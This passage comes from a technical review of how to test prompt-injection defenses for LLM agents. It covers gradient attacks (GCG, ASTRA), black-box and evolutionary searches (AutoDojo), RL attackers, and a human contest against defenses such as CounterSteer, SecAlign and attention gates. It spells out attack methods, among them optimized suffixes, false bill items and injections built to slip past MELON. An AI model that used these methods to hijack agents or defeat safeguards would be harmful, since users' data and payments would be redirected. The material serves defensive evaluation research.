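A limit on the attacker's computation is the hardest limit to justify. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computation because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does for ciphers, but only if the attack is beyond current technology, which rules out a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defense is no more robust than another just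 because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

By that standard, the roughly threefold increase in computation that Shilov and colleagues measured for attention gates is small. Their cap of 10¹⁷ operations was also low, because a serious attacker could use far more computation on one valuable target. A recent data-center GPU, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, would reach the cap in 100 seconds, or in about 17 minutes at a tenth of its peak speed.

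A cap on the attacker's budget is still useful for comparing defenses if each faces the same cap. Cost can also deter an attacker who needs a new injection for every victim and expects to earn little from each. But Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite test can establish security, and that a capable attacker might still succeed.

### Three attacker goals

An attacker can achieve any of the three goals against an email assistant. In a tool hijack, for example, the user asks for a summary, but the agent forwards a confidential message to the attacker. In parameter manipulation, the user asks the agent to send a contract to a lawyer, but the agent sends it to a false address that it found in another email.

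An attacker can abuse delegated authority when a user lets content decide what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to read an email and, if it requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. An attacker can then add an event by sending a fake request. The agent has done what the user asked, so ignoring instructions in emails isn't enough to prevent this. Shilov and colleagues mention installing software as another task that legitimately requires following outside instructions.

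Attack goals can overlap. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, users authorize the agent to make payments based on a document, and Russinovich reports that the winning attack was a false item on a bill. This attack both abuses delegated authority and puts the attacker's value into a legitimate payment.

Excluding an attacker's goal can change a result substantially. CounterSteer left GPT-OSS-20B with an attack success rate of 7.9% on AgentDojo, but the rate fell to zero once Russinovich excluded cases of delegated authority. Both figures are correct, though the zero supports only the narrower claim that the defense stopped every tested attack on users who hadn't delegated authority. Russinovich justified separating these cases after the results were in. The rule depends only on the user's request and applies to every defense alike, which limits the room for bias, but it would have been more convincing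 if it had been fixed in advance.

A scoring rule can also exclude an attacker's goal, in a way that is harder to notice. When Shilov and colleagues tested their trained attacker models, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent's first tool call named the attacker's tool. The 10% success rate they report for attention gates on GPT-OSS-20B therefore leaves out parameter manipulation and attacks that the agent carries out after first making a harmless call.

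All three goals involve actions, but an injection can also distort what the agent tells the user, for example by making a summary misleading. Narisetty and colleagues note that limiting the agent's tools does not prevent this. An internal defense might, but showing that would require a test that treats misleading answers as a separate attacker goal.

### A threat model for an email agent

The following threat model is for a hypothetical test of an email agent that runs on GPT-OSS-20B with an always-on internal defense. The numbers are examples, and an operator with more at stake would assume an attacker with more resources.

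| Choice | Statement |
|---|---|
| Control | The attacker writes the subject and body of an email, up to 1,000 tokens. They can't change the user's message, the system prompt, the tool definitions or the labels that mark text as untrusted. |
| Knowledge | The attacker has the model's weights, the exact parameters of the defense, the system prompt, the tool definitions and 200 typical user requests. They don't know the request under test or the other emails in the inbox. |
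| Feedback | The attacker sees everything on their own copy. From the victim's agent, they learn only whether the action they wanted took place. |
| Tool hijack | The agent sends an email to the attacker when the user didn't ask it to send anything. |
| Parameter manipulation | The agent sends an email that the user asked for, but to an address the attacker chose. |
| Practice budget | For each goal, the attacker can use eight data-center GPUs for 24 hours and 40 hours of human work. |
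| Live budget | The attacker can send ten emails per test case, one at a time. |
| Success | The attacker wins a case if any of the ten emails achieves the goal at any point in the agent's task. |
| Separate results | Testers also run requests that tell the agent to act on instructions in emails, and report those results separately. |
| Out of scope | The test doesn't cover misleading summaries or break-ins to the mail server. |

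## Running white-box attacks and reading a failure to break

Gradient-guided searches over text often fail even against weak defenses, although a white-box attack should be the hardest test a defense can face. A tester who finds no successful attack therefore has to work out whether the defense blocked the attacks or the search missed one that works.

### How gradient attacks on text work

The attacker chooses a target, which is the exact text they want the model to write, such as a call to the email tool. They write an ordinary injection and add a block of tokens, often a suffix, that software can change freely. The software looks for tokens that minimize the loss

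L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is everything the model reads, including the suffix, tᵢ is the target's i-th token, and p is the probability the model gives tᵢ, given x and the earlier target tokens. For a target of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. A loss close to 0 means the model is almost certain to write the whole target.

The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers introduced in 2023 as a way to make models give harmful answers. It begins with arbitrary tokens and improves them one swap at a time. For each token in the suffix, the software computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ should change the loss by roughly

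g · (e′ − e)

For example, let g = (2, −1), e = (1, 0) and e′ = (0, 1). The predicted change in loss is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, so the swap looks promising. The software shortlists the swaps with the best predictions, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process from there.

Pandya and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and a shortlist of 256 replacements for each token, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tried 512 of these at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 texts in total, a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes.

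GCG searches poorly, partly because its gradient-based prediction of a token swap's effect is reliable only for tiny changes to the embedding, and a swap makes a large one. GCG also changes one token per step, so it can get stuck where no single swap helps, even if changing two tokens together would. Finally, the attacker has to send text, which the victim's software may split into different tokens from those the attacker optimized.

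### When gradients gave almost no guidance

Pandya and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied two fine-tuning defenses, SecAlign and StruQ. StruQ, the older of the two, surrounds data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions between them. Earlier GCG attacks had succeeded against StruQ in about 60% of cases but had almost always failed against SecAlign.

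One experiment tested whether the gradients were helping by comparing GCG with a copy that picked its candidate swaps at random. Both versions started from the same tokens and tried the same number of swaps on 50 examples. With one run per example, the guided search's best loss was on average 0.7 higher (worse) than the random search's, with a standard deviation of 8.4. Averaged over more runs, it was 0.2 lower, and the standard deviation fell to 2.5. The gradients therefore made almost no difference on average, and large differences on single examples came mostly from lucky or unlucky starting points.

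They then gave the search a different objective. A model that attended only to the attacker's instruction would presumably follow it, so their attack, ASTRA, tries to direct attention there. For one attention head, the loss is

1 − Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j of the attacker's instruction

where aⱼ is the attention that token j receives when the model is about to write. ASTRA adds up this loss over the heads, giving more weight to heads whose attention strongly affects the target's probability and dropping the least sensitive 75%. After 350 steps on this objective, it switches to the usual one for 150 steps.

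The table shows how often each attack made models defended by SecAlign begin their answer with "Hacked", in 40 cases per model:

| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 20 tokens, ASTRA's lead is only three cases on Llama (8 to 5) but 17 on Mistral. Adding five tokens nearly tripled the success of both attacks on Llama. Against StruQ on Mistral, GCG alone broke 28 of 40 cases, and ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12. On Llama, GCG alone broke 23 of 40, and ASTRA then broke 8 of the remaining 17.

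Even plain GCG did much better against SecAlign here than in the developers' own tests, although both allowed 20 tokens. Starting points may explain part of the difference, since Pandya and colleagues found that they matter enough to recommend random starts over a fixed initial string. All these rates refute the near-zero figure, though they come from an easy setting for the attacker, who saw the model's whole context and needed only one word of output.

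This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, but the cause is probably different. Image defenses such as k-winners-take-all broke the gradient by design, and attackers could repair it. SecAlign only changes the model's weights, so its gradients are accurate for tiny changes but carry little information about the effect of swapping a whole token. Pandya and colleagues ran the comparison with random swaps only on defended models, so the problem may affect text attacks in general. Smoothing the gradient won't fix it, so a tester has to try a different objective or a better search algorithm.

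### Letting an AI agent improve the attack

AI agents can write better attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), Alexander Panfilov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks, a fixed computing budget and a script that scored new attacks. The agents wrote search algorithms rather than the injections themselves, and built on those that scored well.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 100 experiments on three small undefended models, trying to make them output ten random tokens. The best resulting algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained with the revised SecAlign recipe. The best earlier method, after automated tuning, reached 82%. The agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. Most of its progress came from combining and tuning known attacks, so a developer who tests only with standard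 GCG leaves out many attack techniques that are already public. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defense.

Shilov and colleagues, who include five of *Claudini*'s six researchers, used the method to attack their own attention gates. They started with one of its strongest attacks and had GPT-5.6 Sol improve it over 50 rounds against GPT-OSS-20B with the gates on. Sol could read the weights, the gates and all earlier results, but could not change the six development cases, the computing budget or the test for success. Each attack optimized a 120-token suffix for each case, using up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's tool call.

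The attack with the lowest average loss, 0.245, succeeded in none of the six cases, while V38, which Shilov and colleagues selected, had a loss of 0.344 and succeeded in three. A low loss can mislead because each token's loss is calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place. Suppose a 30-token target has a first token with probability 0.01 and 29 others with probability 0.99 each. The average loss per token is only 0.16, but the model will almost never write the first token, so it rarely gets to the rest.

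### The attack on attention gates got through

Shilov and colleagues ran V38 on 100 AgentDojo cases and 100 InjecAgent cases that were not used to develop it. At the full budget, it broke 90% of the InjecAgent cases with the gates on, compared with 95% for the undefended model and 100% for SecAlign. It also broke more than 50% of the AgentDojo cases with the gates on. A standard static attack had failed against all three models on those AgentDojo cases, so the extra successes came from optimization.

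What the gates did was raise the cost. This table gives the operations per case that V38 needed to reach a 50% success rate:

| Test | Undefended and SecAlign | Attention gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 to 2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 to 3.6 times |

If anything, the comparison is biased against the gates, because Sol developed V38 specifically to attack them. The roughly threefold increase in attacker effort is therefore credible, regardless of how much security it provides. By contrast, attacking a model with SecAlign took about as much effort as attacking one with no defense.

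The 90% figure counts a case as broken if any suffix found during the attack worked. If the attacker could use only the suffix with the lowest loss, the rate would be 84%. The higher figure is more relevant because an attacker with a private copy of the model can test every suffix before sending one.

The original attack, before the 50 rounds, succeeded in only 2% of the InjecAgent cases with the gates on. If Shilov and colleagues had stopped there, the gates would have looked nearly unbreakable on that benchmark. But the same attack succeeded in just 31% of the cases on the undefended model, which was a warning sign. A search that fails about two-thirds of the time without a defense can't establish much about a defended model.

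Results on the same InjecAgent goals also show how much access can matter. The best attacker that saw only the model's outputs reached 10% against the gates, whereas V38 had the weights, the full context and a separate search for every case.

Results on Llama-3.3-70B are less certain because each attack takes much more compute. Shilov and colleagues raised the compute budget 50-fold and could still run only 20 AgentDojo cases. V38 succeeded in 12 cases against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates. Both defenses seem to help, but their results differ by only one case.

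### CounterSteer against an attacker with the exact vector

Russinovich ran GCG with the exact steering vector and dose that CounterSteer uses on GPT-OSS-20B, computing gradients through the steered model. The attack targeted a tool hijack in each of 52 development cases, with up to 500 steps and one starting point per case, and succeeded in 2 (3.8%). An earlier run with 16 cases and half as many steps had no successes.

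This is a good result for CounterSteer, but it is hard to tell how strong the attack was. On the undefended model, the same suffixes succeeded in 22 of the 52 cases, while the injection without any suffix succeeded in 26. The suffixes may have done worse because GCG had optimized them against the steered model, and one of the two that succeeded against that model worked only with steering on. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that GCG could improve on a plain injection in this setting. In a smaller test, suffixes optimized on the undefended model succeeded there in 5 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to show whether GCG helps.

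Russinovich regards two further sets of runs as inconclusive. The first targeted parameter manipulation on GPT-OSS-20B, again in 52 cases. Russinovich used GCG to try to make the model write the corrupted tool call immediately, but in all 306 real compromises Russinovich had observed, the model reasoned first. The one apparent success was identical to the plain injection's output. Under a rule fixed in advance, Russinovich therefore could not count the result as evidence of robustness.

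A second version placed the target after the model's own reasoning. This matched how real compromises happen, but the optimization problem kept changing because a new suffix can alter the reasoning that comes before the call. In 51 of the 52 cases, the loss stopped improving, usually while still high, and no optimized suffix caused a compromise. Yet a simple black-box search over ordinary wordings often succeeded at the same kind of attack, so the gradient attack had evidently missed existing weaknesses.

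The other inconclusive runs attacked Qwen3-30B. GCG failed in all 16 cases, with three starts each. But the loss was still falling in 31 of the 48 runs when they reached the 250-step limit. On the undefended model, GCG added only one success to the 10 that plain injections achieved. GCG was again optimizing for an immediate tool call, which none of the successful attacks on this reasoning model had produced. A longer search with a better target might well give a different result.

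### AIR's gradient results

Kariyappa and Suh used a version of GCG with momentum to test AIR, which adds a learned trust signal at every layer. Momentum carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps so that the search changes direction less erratically. The attack tried to make the model write "hacked!" in 208 single exchanges by optimizing 100 tokens placed before the injected instruction.

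They compared AIR with two ways of marking trust only at the input, special markers and ISE. Each model went through one of two kinds of adversarial training, supervised fine-tuning or the preference method that SecAlign uses:

| Model and training | No defense | Markers | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 77.5% | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
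| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 99.5% | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 99.5% | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 99.5% | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 99.5% | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Kariyappa and Suh summarize this as a 1.6- to 9.2-fold reduction in attack success compared with the next best method. The last row is outside that range, because a drop from 4% to 2.8% is only 1.4-fold. AIR still did best in every row, and the first column shows the attack was strong enough to break undefended models.

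It is less clear how AIR would do against a longer search. The attack ran for 200 steps on models with preference training and only 50 on the others, compared with 500 in the San Diego study. Computing time is a likely reason, since each example took about half an hour on one GPU, or about 100 GPU-hours for a single defended model. Llama-3.1-8B with markers and preference training is essentially SecAlign, and its attack success rate of 13% is far below the 72.5% that ASTRA reached against SecAlign on a similar model with fewer added tokens. The two setups differ in other ways, but AIR's low figures might also rise under a stronger attack.

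The success rates were also computed from the probability the model gave to the target phrase, not from text it generated. These two measures can disagree, as they did when an attack on the gates reached a low loss but failed.

### What small counts can rule out

When Russinovich attacked CounterSteer through a rebuilt copy of the defense, none of 12 attempts succeeded. That is too few attempts to show that the true success rate is near zero. If the rate were 10%, the chance of no successes in 12 independent attempts would be 28% (0.9¹²). Even at 24%, the chance would be about 4%.

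A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. Russinovich uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For s successes in n attempts, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no successes, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84). For 12 attempts this is 3.84/15.84, or 24%. Here are the intervals for some of the counts above, with two larger samples for comparison:

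| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 24% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% to 19% |
| 2 of 52 | 1% to 13% |
| 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 0 of 380 | 0% to 1.0% |

To claim an attack success rate below 1%, a tester needs about 380 cases with no successful attack. At half an hour of GPU time per case, the test takes about 190 GPU-hours, which is expensive but feasible.

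The attempts also have to be independent. The 48 runs on Qwen3-30B were three tries at each of 16 cases, and if one try at a case fails, the next is likely to fail too. Russinovich puts the upper limit at about 21%. Treating the runs as 48 separate cases would give 7%.

An interval also applies only to the attack that the tester ran. The original attack on the gates succeeded in 2 of 100 InjecAgent cases, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 7%. The V38 attack then succeeded in 90 of the same 100 cases. Running the original attack on more cases would only have narrowed the interval around 2%.

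### Checks to run when an attack fails

The tester first runs an undefended control, repeating the whole search on the model without the defense and comparing the result with a plain injection that has no optimized tokens. If the search improves little on the plain injection, its failure against the defended model is uninformative. Replaying suffixes built for the defended model isn't a substitute, because they may depend on the defense. The AIR and V38 tests have convincing controls, but the CounterSteer runs do not.

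Testing at a single budget can also mislead. On InjecAgent, V38 needed about 10¹⁶ operations to break half the undefended cases and three times as many with the gates on. By 10¹⁷ operations, the difference in success rate was down to five percentage points. Reporting only the smaller budget would have made the gates look much more protective than they are. Pandya and colleagues recommend plotting success against the attacker's budget, and would call a defense strong if success rises only slightly when the budget grows a lot. If the curve is still climbing at the end, or the loss is still falling, the search was too short.

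To compare guided with unguided search, the tester only has to replace the gradient's shortlist with random swaps and keep everything else the same. If the two do equally well over several random starts, the attack is in effect a random search, however much access the attacker had. None of the tests on the gates, CounterSteer or AIR included this comparison.

All of those tests also used the target's probability as the objective. ASTRA's success suggests trying other objectives, chosen to suit the defense. Against attention gates, the attacker could maximize the attention that the injected instruction receives after gating. Against CounterSteer, the attacker could look for an injection that works even though its hidden states have little component along the steering direction. Such an injection may not depend on the signal that the defense is meant to suppress. Russinovich lists this as an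 attack that nobody has measured. For a reasoning model, the target should also be placed where it appears in real compromises. The tester should always let the model generate freely before counting a success.

Finally, the gradients have to pass through the defense. This is straightforward for attention gates, CounterSteer and AIR because each is a smooth operation. The tester can check the gradient by moving an embedding slightly and seeing whether the change in loss matches the change calculated from the gradient. Purely as a diagnostic, they can also let the attack edit the embeddings directly, as Schwinn did with circuit breakers. If even this attack fails, the most likely explanation is a faulty gradient or a badly chosen target. If it succeeds while every text attack fails, either text can't produce the hidden states that the attack needs or the search hasn't found the right text.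 The tester can't determine which from a gradient attack alone.

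## Searching for attacks with outputs alone

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still send an injection, watch what the agent does, reword it and try again. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues used searches like this to get past twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

In all their attacks, something proposes attack texts, the tester scores them against the defended model, and the best ones guide the next round of proposals. The researchers tried four ways of proposing texts: gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a language model that rewrites promising attempts in an evolutionary search, and people. They used gradients against only one defense, a protective prompt called RPO, and reinforcement learning did slightly better against it (98% versus 96%).

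The table shows the best automated results. Those for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the filters come from agents built on Gemini-2.5 Pro.

| Type of defense | Defenses | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
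| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Checks the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 89% |

The evolutionary search had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. Against undefended Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded in every case, with a median of 14 attempts to the first success. Against Meta-SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training, it succeeded in 96% of cases, with a median of 37 attempts. The extra training therefore slowed the search but rarely stopped it, although static attacks on Meta-SecAlign had succeeded only 5% of the time.

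GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Static attacks never hijacked it, even without a defense. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense and 47% of cases with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates but didn't test this.

Knowing the defense helped the attacker in one case. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search without information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the search MELON's paper and code, it soon found injections that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

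### The attack on circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are the only defense of the twelve designed around the model's internal representations. They redirect the hidden states behind harmful output. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack circuit breakers on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content.

The attacker was a language model without safety training that had the methods section of the circuit-breakers paper in its prompt. In each session it wrote a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, analyzed what had gone wrong and tried again, for five attempts in all. It ran 32 sessions per request, and only the best attempt in each session counted. Training then adjusted the attacker's weights to favor what it had written in the more successful sessions. The attack success rate reached 100%.

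Unlike Schwinn's attack on the input embeddings, this one used ordinary prompts, so someone who can only send the model text can exploit the weakness. Its success also counts against Zou and colleagues' argument that circuit breakers should stop any attack. Either some harmful output comes from states that the training didn't cover, or the training didn't reliably disrupt the states it did cover.

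The attacker had access to more than the model's finished answers. Half of the score came from a classifier that classified the answer as harmful or not, and the other half measured the probability the defended model assigned to the harmful target text. Few commercial services reveal enough to calculate this probability, but anyone can calculate it with an open model.

HarmBench also tests jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the whole user message. An attacker who injects instructions through an email has to get the agent to follow them even though the user wants something else. The result shows that a defense can reshape hidden states and still fail completely against a text search, but it doesn't predict how well a defense such as CounterSteer would work in an agent.

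### What people found

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each of the 40 challenges combined an AgentDojo task with an attacker's goal. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They didn't know whether a defense was running. For every challenge, at least one person succeeded.

Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, people collectively broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. The comparison favors people because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search attempted each one once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

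Most individual submissions failed. About 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If each submission independently had that chance, an attacker would need about 350 for a 50% chance of at least one success, and a crowd could make that many much more easily than one person. These success rates are a poor way to rank defenses because they depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted. With Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting.

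### How AutoDojo searches

A contest is expensive, and nobody can repeat it exactly for each new defense. AutoDojo automates the search with much less feedback. It works on one attacker goal and one place for the injection at a time. For example, the goal might be a payment to the attacker's account, with the injection placed in a bill that the agent will read.

The loop starts with seeds, which are injections from existing attacks. AutoDojo puts each one in the bill and counts how many user tasks end with the agent carrying out the attacker's goal. A language model then reads the five best attempts with their scores and diagnoses why some worked better and what kind of defense may be running. It writes one new injection by revising a good attempt, combining two, or switching to another style if recent changes haven't helped. AutoDojo scores the new injection and repeats the process, normally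 for six rounds.

Scoring each attack text on several user tasks gives the search a graded score, so it can compare texts more reliably than it could from a single success or failure. If ten users' requests involve the same bill, a wording that works on six of them is better than one that works on two. A real attacker could get similar information by counting the payments that arrive.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models. These are some of the attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases:

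| Defense | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The number falls in the first row because AutoDojo's score includes only newly written injections, even if a seed worked better. An attacker would use the more effective injection, so the real risk is at least as high as the larger number in each row.

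PIGuard removes sentences that look like instructions. AutoDojo got past it in one attack by writing the attacker's payment as ordinary billing details, with no sentence that read as a command. CaMeL instead checks where the values in a tool call came from, so rewording doesn't help the attacker. However, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 66.7%.

AutoDojo succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 54.2% of cases in which the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. When the request specified the action and all its details, the rate was 17.3%. The figure for vague requests is imprecise because they made up only 24 of the 389 cases, but most other defenses that screen or mark text showed the same pattern.

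More information about the defense didn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the optimizing model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model's injections were aimed at getting past the filter, and the agent ignored them. Similar information improved the search against MELON, so a tester should run the search both with and without such information and report the higher success rate.

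### CounterSteer and its rivals under AutoDojo

None of those ten defenses changes a model's internal processing. Russinovich ran AutoDojo against several that do, including CounterSteer, which subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden states of every tool result. The test covered 36 combinations of environment, attacker goal and injection site, and the table gives the average success rate after six rounds:

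| Defense | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | not tested |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| SecAlign | 16.0% | not tested | not tested |
| PromptGuard | 52.7% | 67.0% | 36.9% |

These figures count the seeds as well as the new injections, so they aren't comparable with those of Ma and colleagues.

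On the first two models, CounterSteer cut the attacker's success to about a quarter. AGRI, which inserts a warning into the model's reasoning when a probe detects an injection, blocked attacks slightly better on GPT-OSS-20B but kept only 78.0% of benign utility, compared with 90.6% for CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI caused no measurable loss of utility but let through more than twice as many attacks as CounterSteer. CachePrune was weaker than CounterSteer on both models. The AGRI and CachePrune figures again come from Russinovich's reimplementations.

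CounterSteer was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered the success rate by less than a fifth, from 37.7% to 30.7%. CachePrune did better. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on this model too low to separate the defenses. That is a fair reason not to rank CounterSteer below CachePrune, but so small a drop still isn't evidence of strong protection. The claim that CounterSteer cuts the success rate of adaptive attacks to a quarter rests on two models. The remaining two models it supports, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air, were not tested against adaptive attacks.

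Most of the attacks that beat CounterSteer on GPT-OSS-20B were in the banking environment, where the average success rate was 45.8%. Since each environment supplied 12 of the 36 combinations, the average for Slack and travel together works out at about 3%. Only the banking tasks involve delegated payments, which an attacker can exploit by adding a false item to a bill. SecAlign had almost the same weakness, with 47% in banking and zero elsewhere.

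The seeds alone reached a 14.7% success rate against CounterSteer, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. Rewording may be of little use against CounterSteer, but six rounds is also a short search. When Ma and colleagues doubled the rounds against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate rose from 28.0% to 30.8%, with most of the gain in travel tasks. Ma and colleagues' instructions to the optimizing model also describe only filters, changes to the prompt and limits on actions. If Russinovich kept those instructions, they directed the attacker at the wrong kinds of defense.

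SecAlign's score is another reason for caution. SecAlign did about as well as CounterSteer here, yet Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases with a search that could make up to 800 attempts and see the agent's full output. Shilov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train attackers that beat a version of SecAlign on GPT-OSS-20B 85% of the time. The models, training recipes and benchmarks differ, so these results don't show what a longer search would do to CounterSteer. But a defense that scores 16% after six rounds could still fail against a more persistent attacker.

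### Twenty-four ways to word an attack

Russinovich also searched over wordings directly, trying all 24 combinations of six levels of claimed authority and four voices on 18 development cases for tool hijacks and 18 for parameter manipulation. The target was GPT-OSS-20B with CounterSteer on. A case counted as broken if any wording worked.

The search broke 3 of the 18 tool-hijack cases and 13 of the 18 parameter cases. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide (6% to 39% and 49% to 88%), but they don't overlap. The tool-hijack search was not run without CounterSteer, so its result doesn't show how many attacks the defense stopped.

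For parameter manipulation, the same search against other defenses provides a comparison:

| Defense | Cases broken | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate per try, an improvement over Spotlighting and CachePrune, but an attacker with 24 tries still succeeded in most cases. SecAlign did much better, although its training had included the same kinds of wording. CounterSteer had a similar advantage, because the wordings came from the set used to find its steering vector. The search therefore stayed close to attacks that both defenses were built for, and an attacker free to write anything might do better against either.

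### What repeated tries add up to

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the tool-hijack search, 3 of 432 tries succeeded, or 0.7%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 24 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.993²⁴, or about 15%. This predicts between two and three broken cases out of 18, and the search broke three. A defense that stops more than 99% of individual attempts can still fail in about one case in six when an attacker tries 24 wordings.

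For parameter manipulation, p was 30.3%. The formula gives more than 99.9%, so all 18 cases should have broken, but five survived all 24 wordings. In the other 13, an average of 42% of the wordings worked. The tries weren't independent, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose half of all cases broke 60% of the time and the other half never did. The average success per try would be 30%, but no number of tries would break more than half the cases.

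This makes it risky to extrapolate from a small search. The three successful tool hijacks came from three different cases. If all 18 cases were equally vulnerable, 100 similar wordings would break about half of them, but if the other 15 were immune, the total would stay at three. Three successes are too few to tell which is true. Testers should report both the success rate per try and the share of cases broken, because the two together can show whether some cases are more vulnerable than others.

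### Why parameter manipulation survives

One of the most effective wordings against CounterSteer was a bland correction to a value, which succeeded about half the time, as often as the best impersonation of someone with authority. Russinovich found the steering vector using injections that mostly claimed some authority. CounterSteer reduced the success of attacks that made such claims by 65% to 79%, but reduced the success of a plain instruction without one by only 34%.

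This suggests that a false value doesn't depend on the internal signal that CounterSteer suppresses. It fits the earlier finding that probes could detect the decision as the model wrote the value, but not in the injected text. The probes also failed at the end of the prompt and on the tokens between the injection and the start of the response, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.53. But the probes were linear, so the prompt might contain an earlier sign of the decision that they couldn't detect.

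Steering the model while it writes did little here, just as it had hardly helped against fixed attacks. The success rate per try fell by about a third, but the wording search still succeeded in 11 of the 18 cases, compared with 13 without steering.

Russinovich rejected a different modification after it did worse than the existing version of CounterSteer on held-out web pages. The modification had cut the attacker's success rate per try in the parameter search from 30.3% to 14.1%, and had beaten the existing version on every development comparison. On the held-out pages, parameter attacks succeeded in 4 of 24 cases (16.7%) against the modified version and 1 of 24 (4.2%) against the existing one. The samples were small, but the reversal illustrates how easily a developer can tune a defense to the attacks used to test it.

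CounterSteer depends on tool-result boundaries and doesn't edit what the model itself writes. This also suggests a more direct attack, in which the injection gets the model to repeat an instruction in its own words. Russinovich tried two versions. In the first, the model repeated the instruction in one reply in 12 of 18 undefended episodes but never acted on it in a later one, so the test couldn't show whether CounterSteer helps. In the second, the model had to repeat the instruction and act on it in the same response. This worked in 3 of 24 cases without the defense and none with it, a difference too small to rule out chance.

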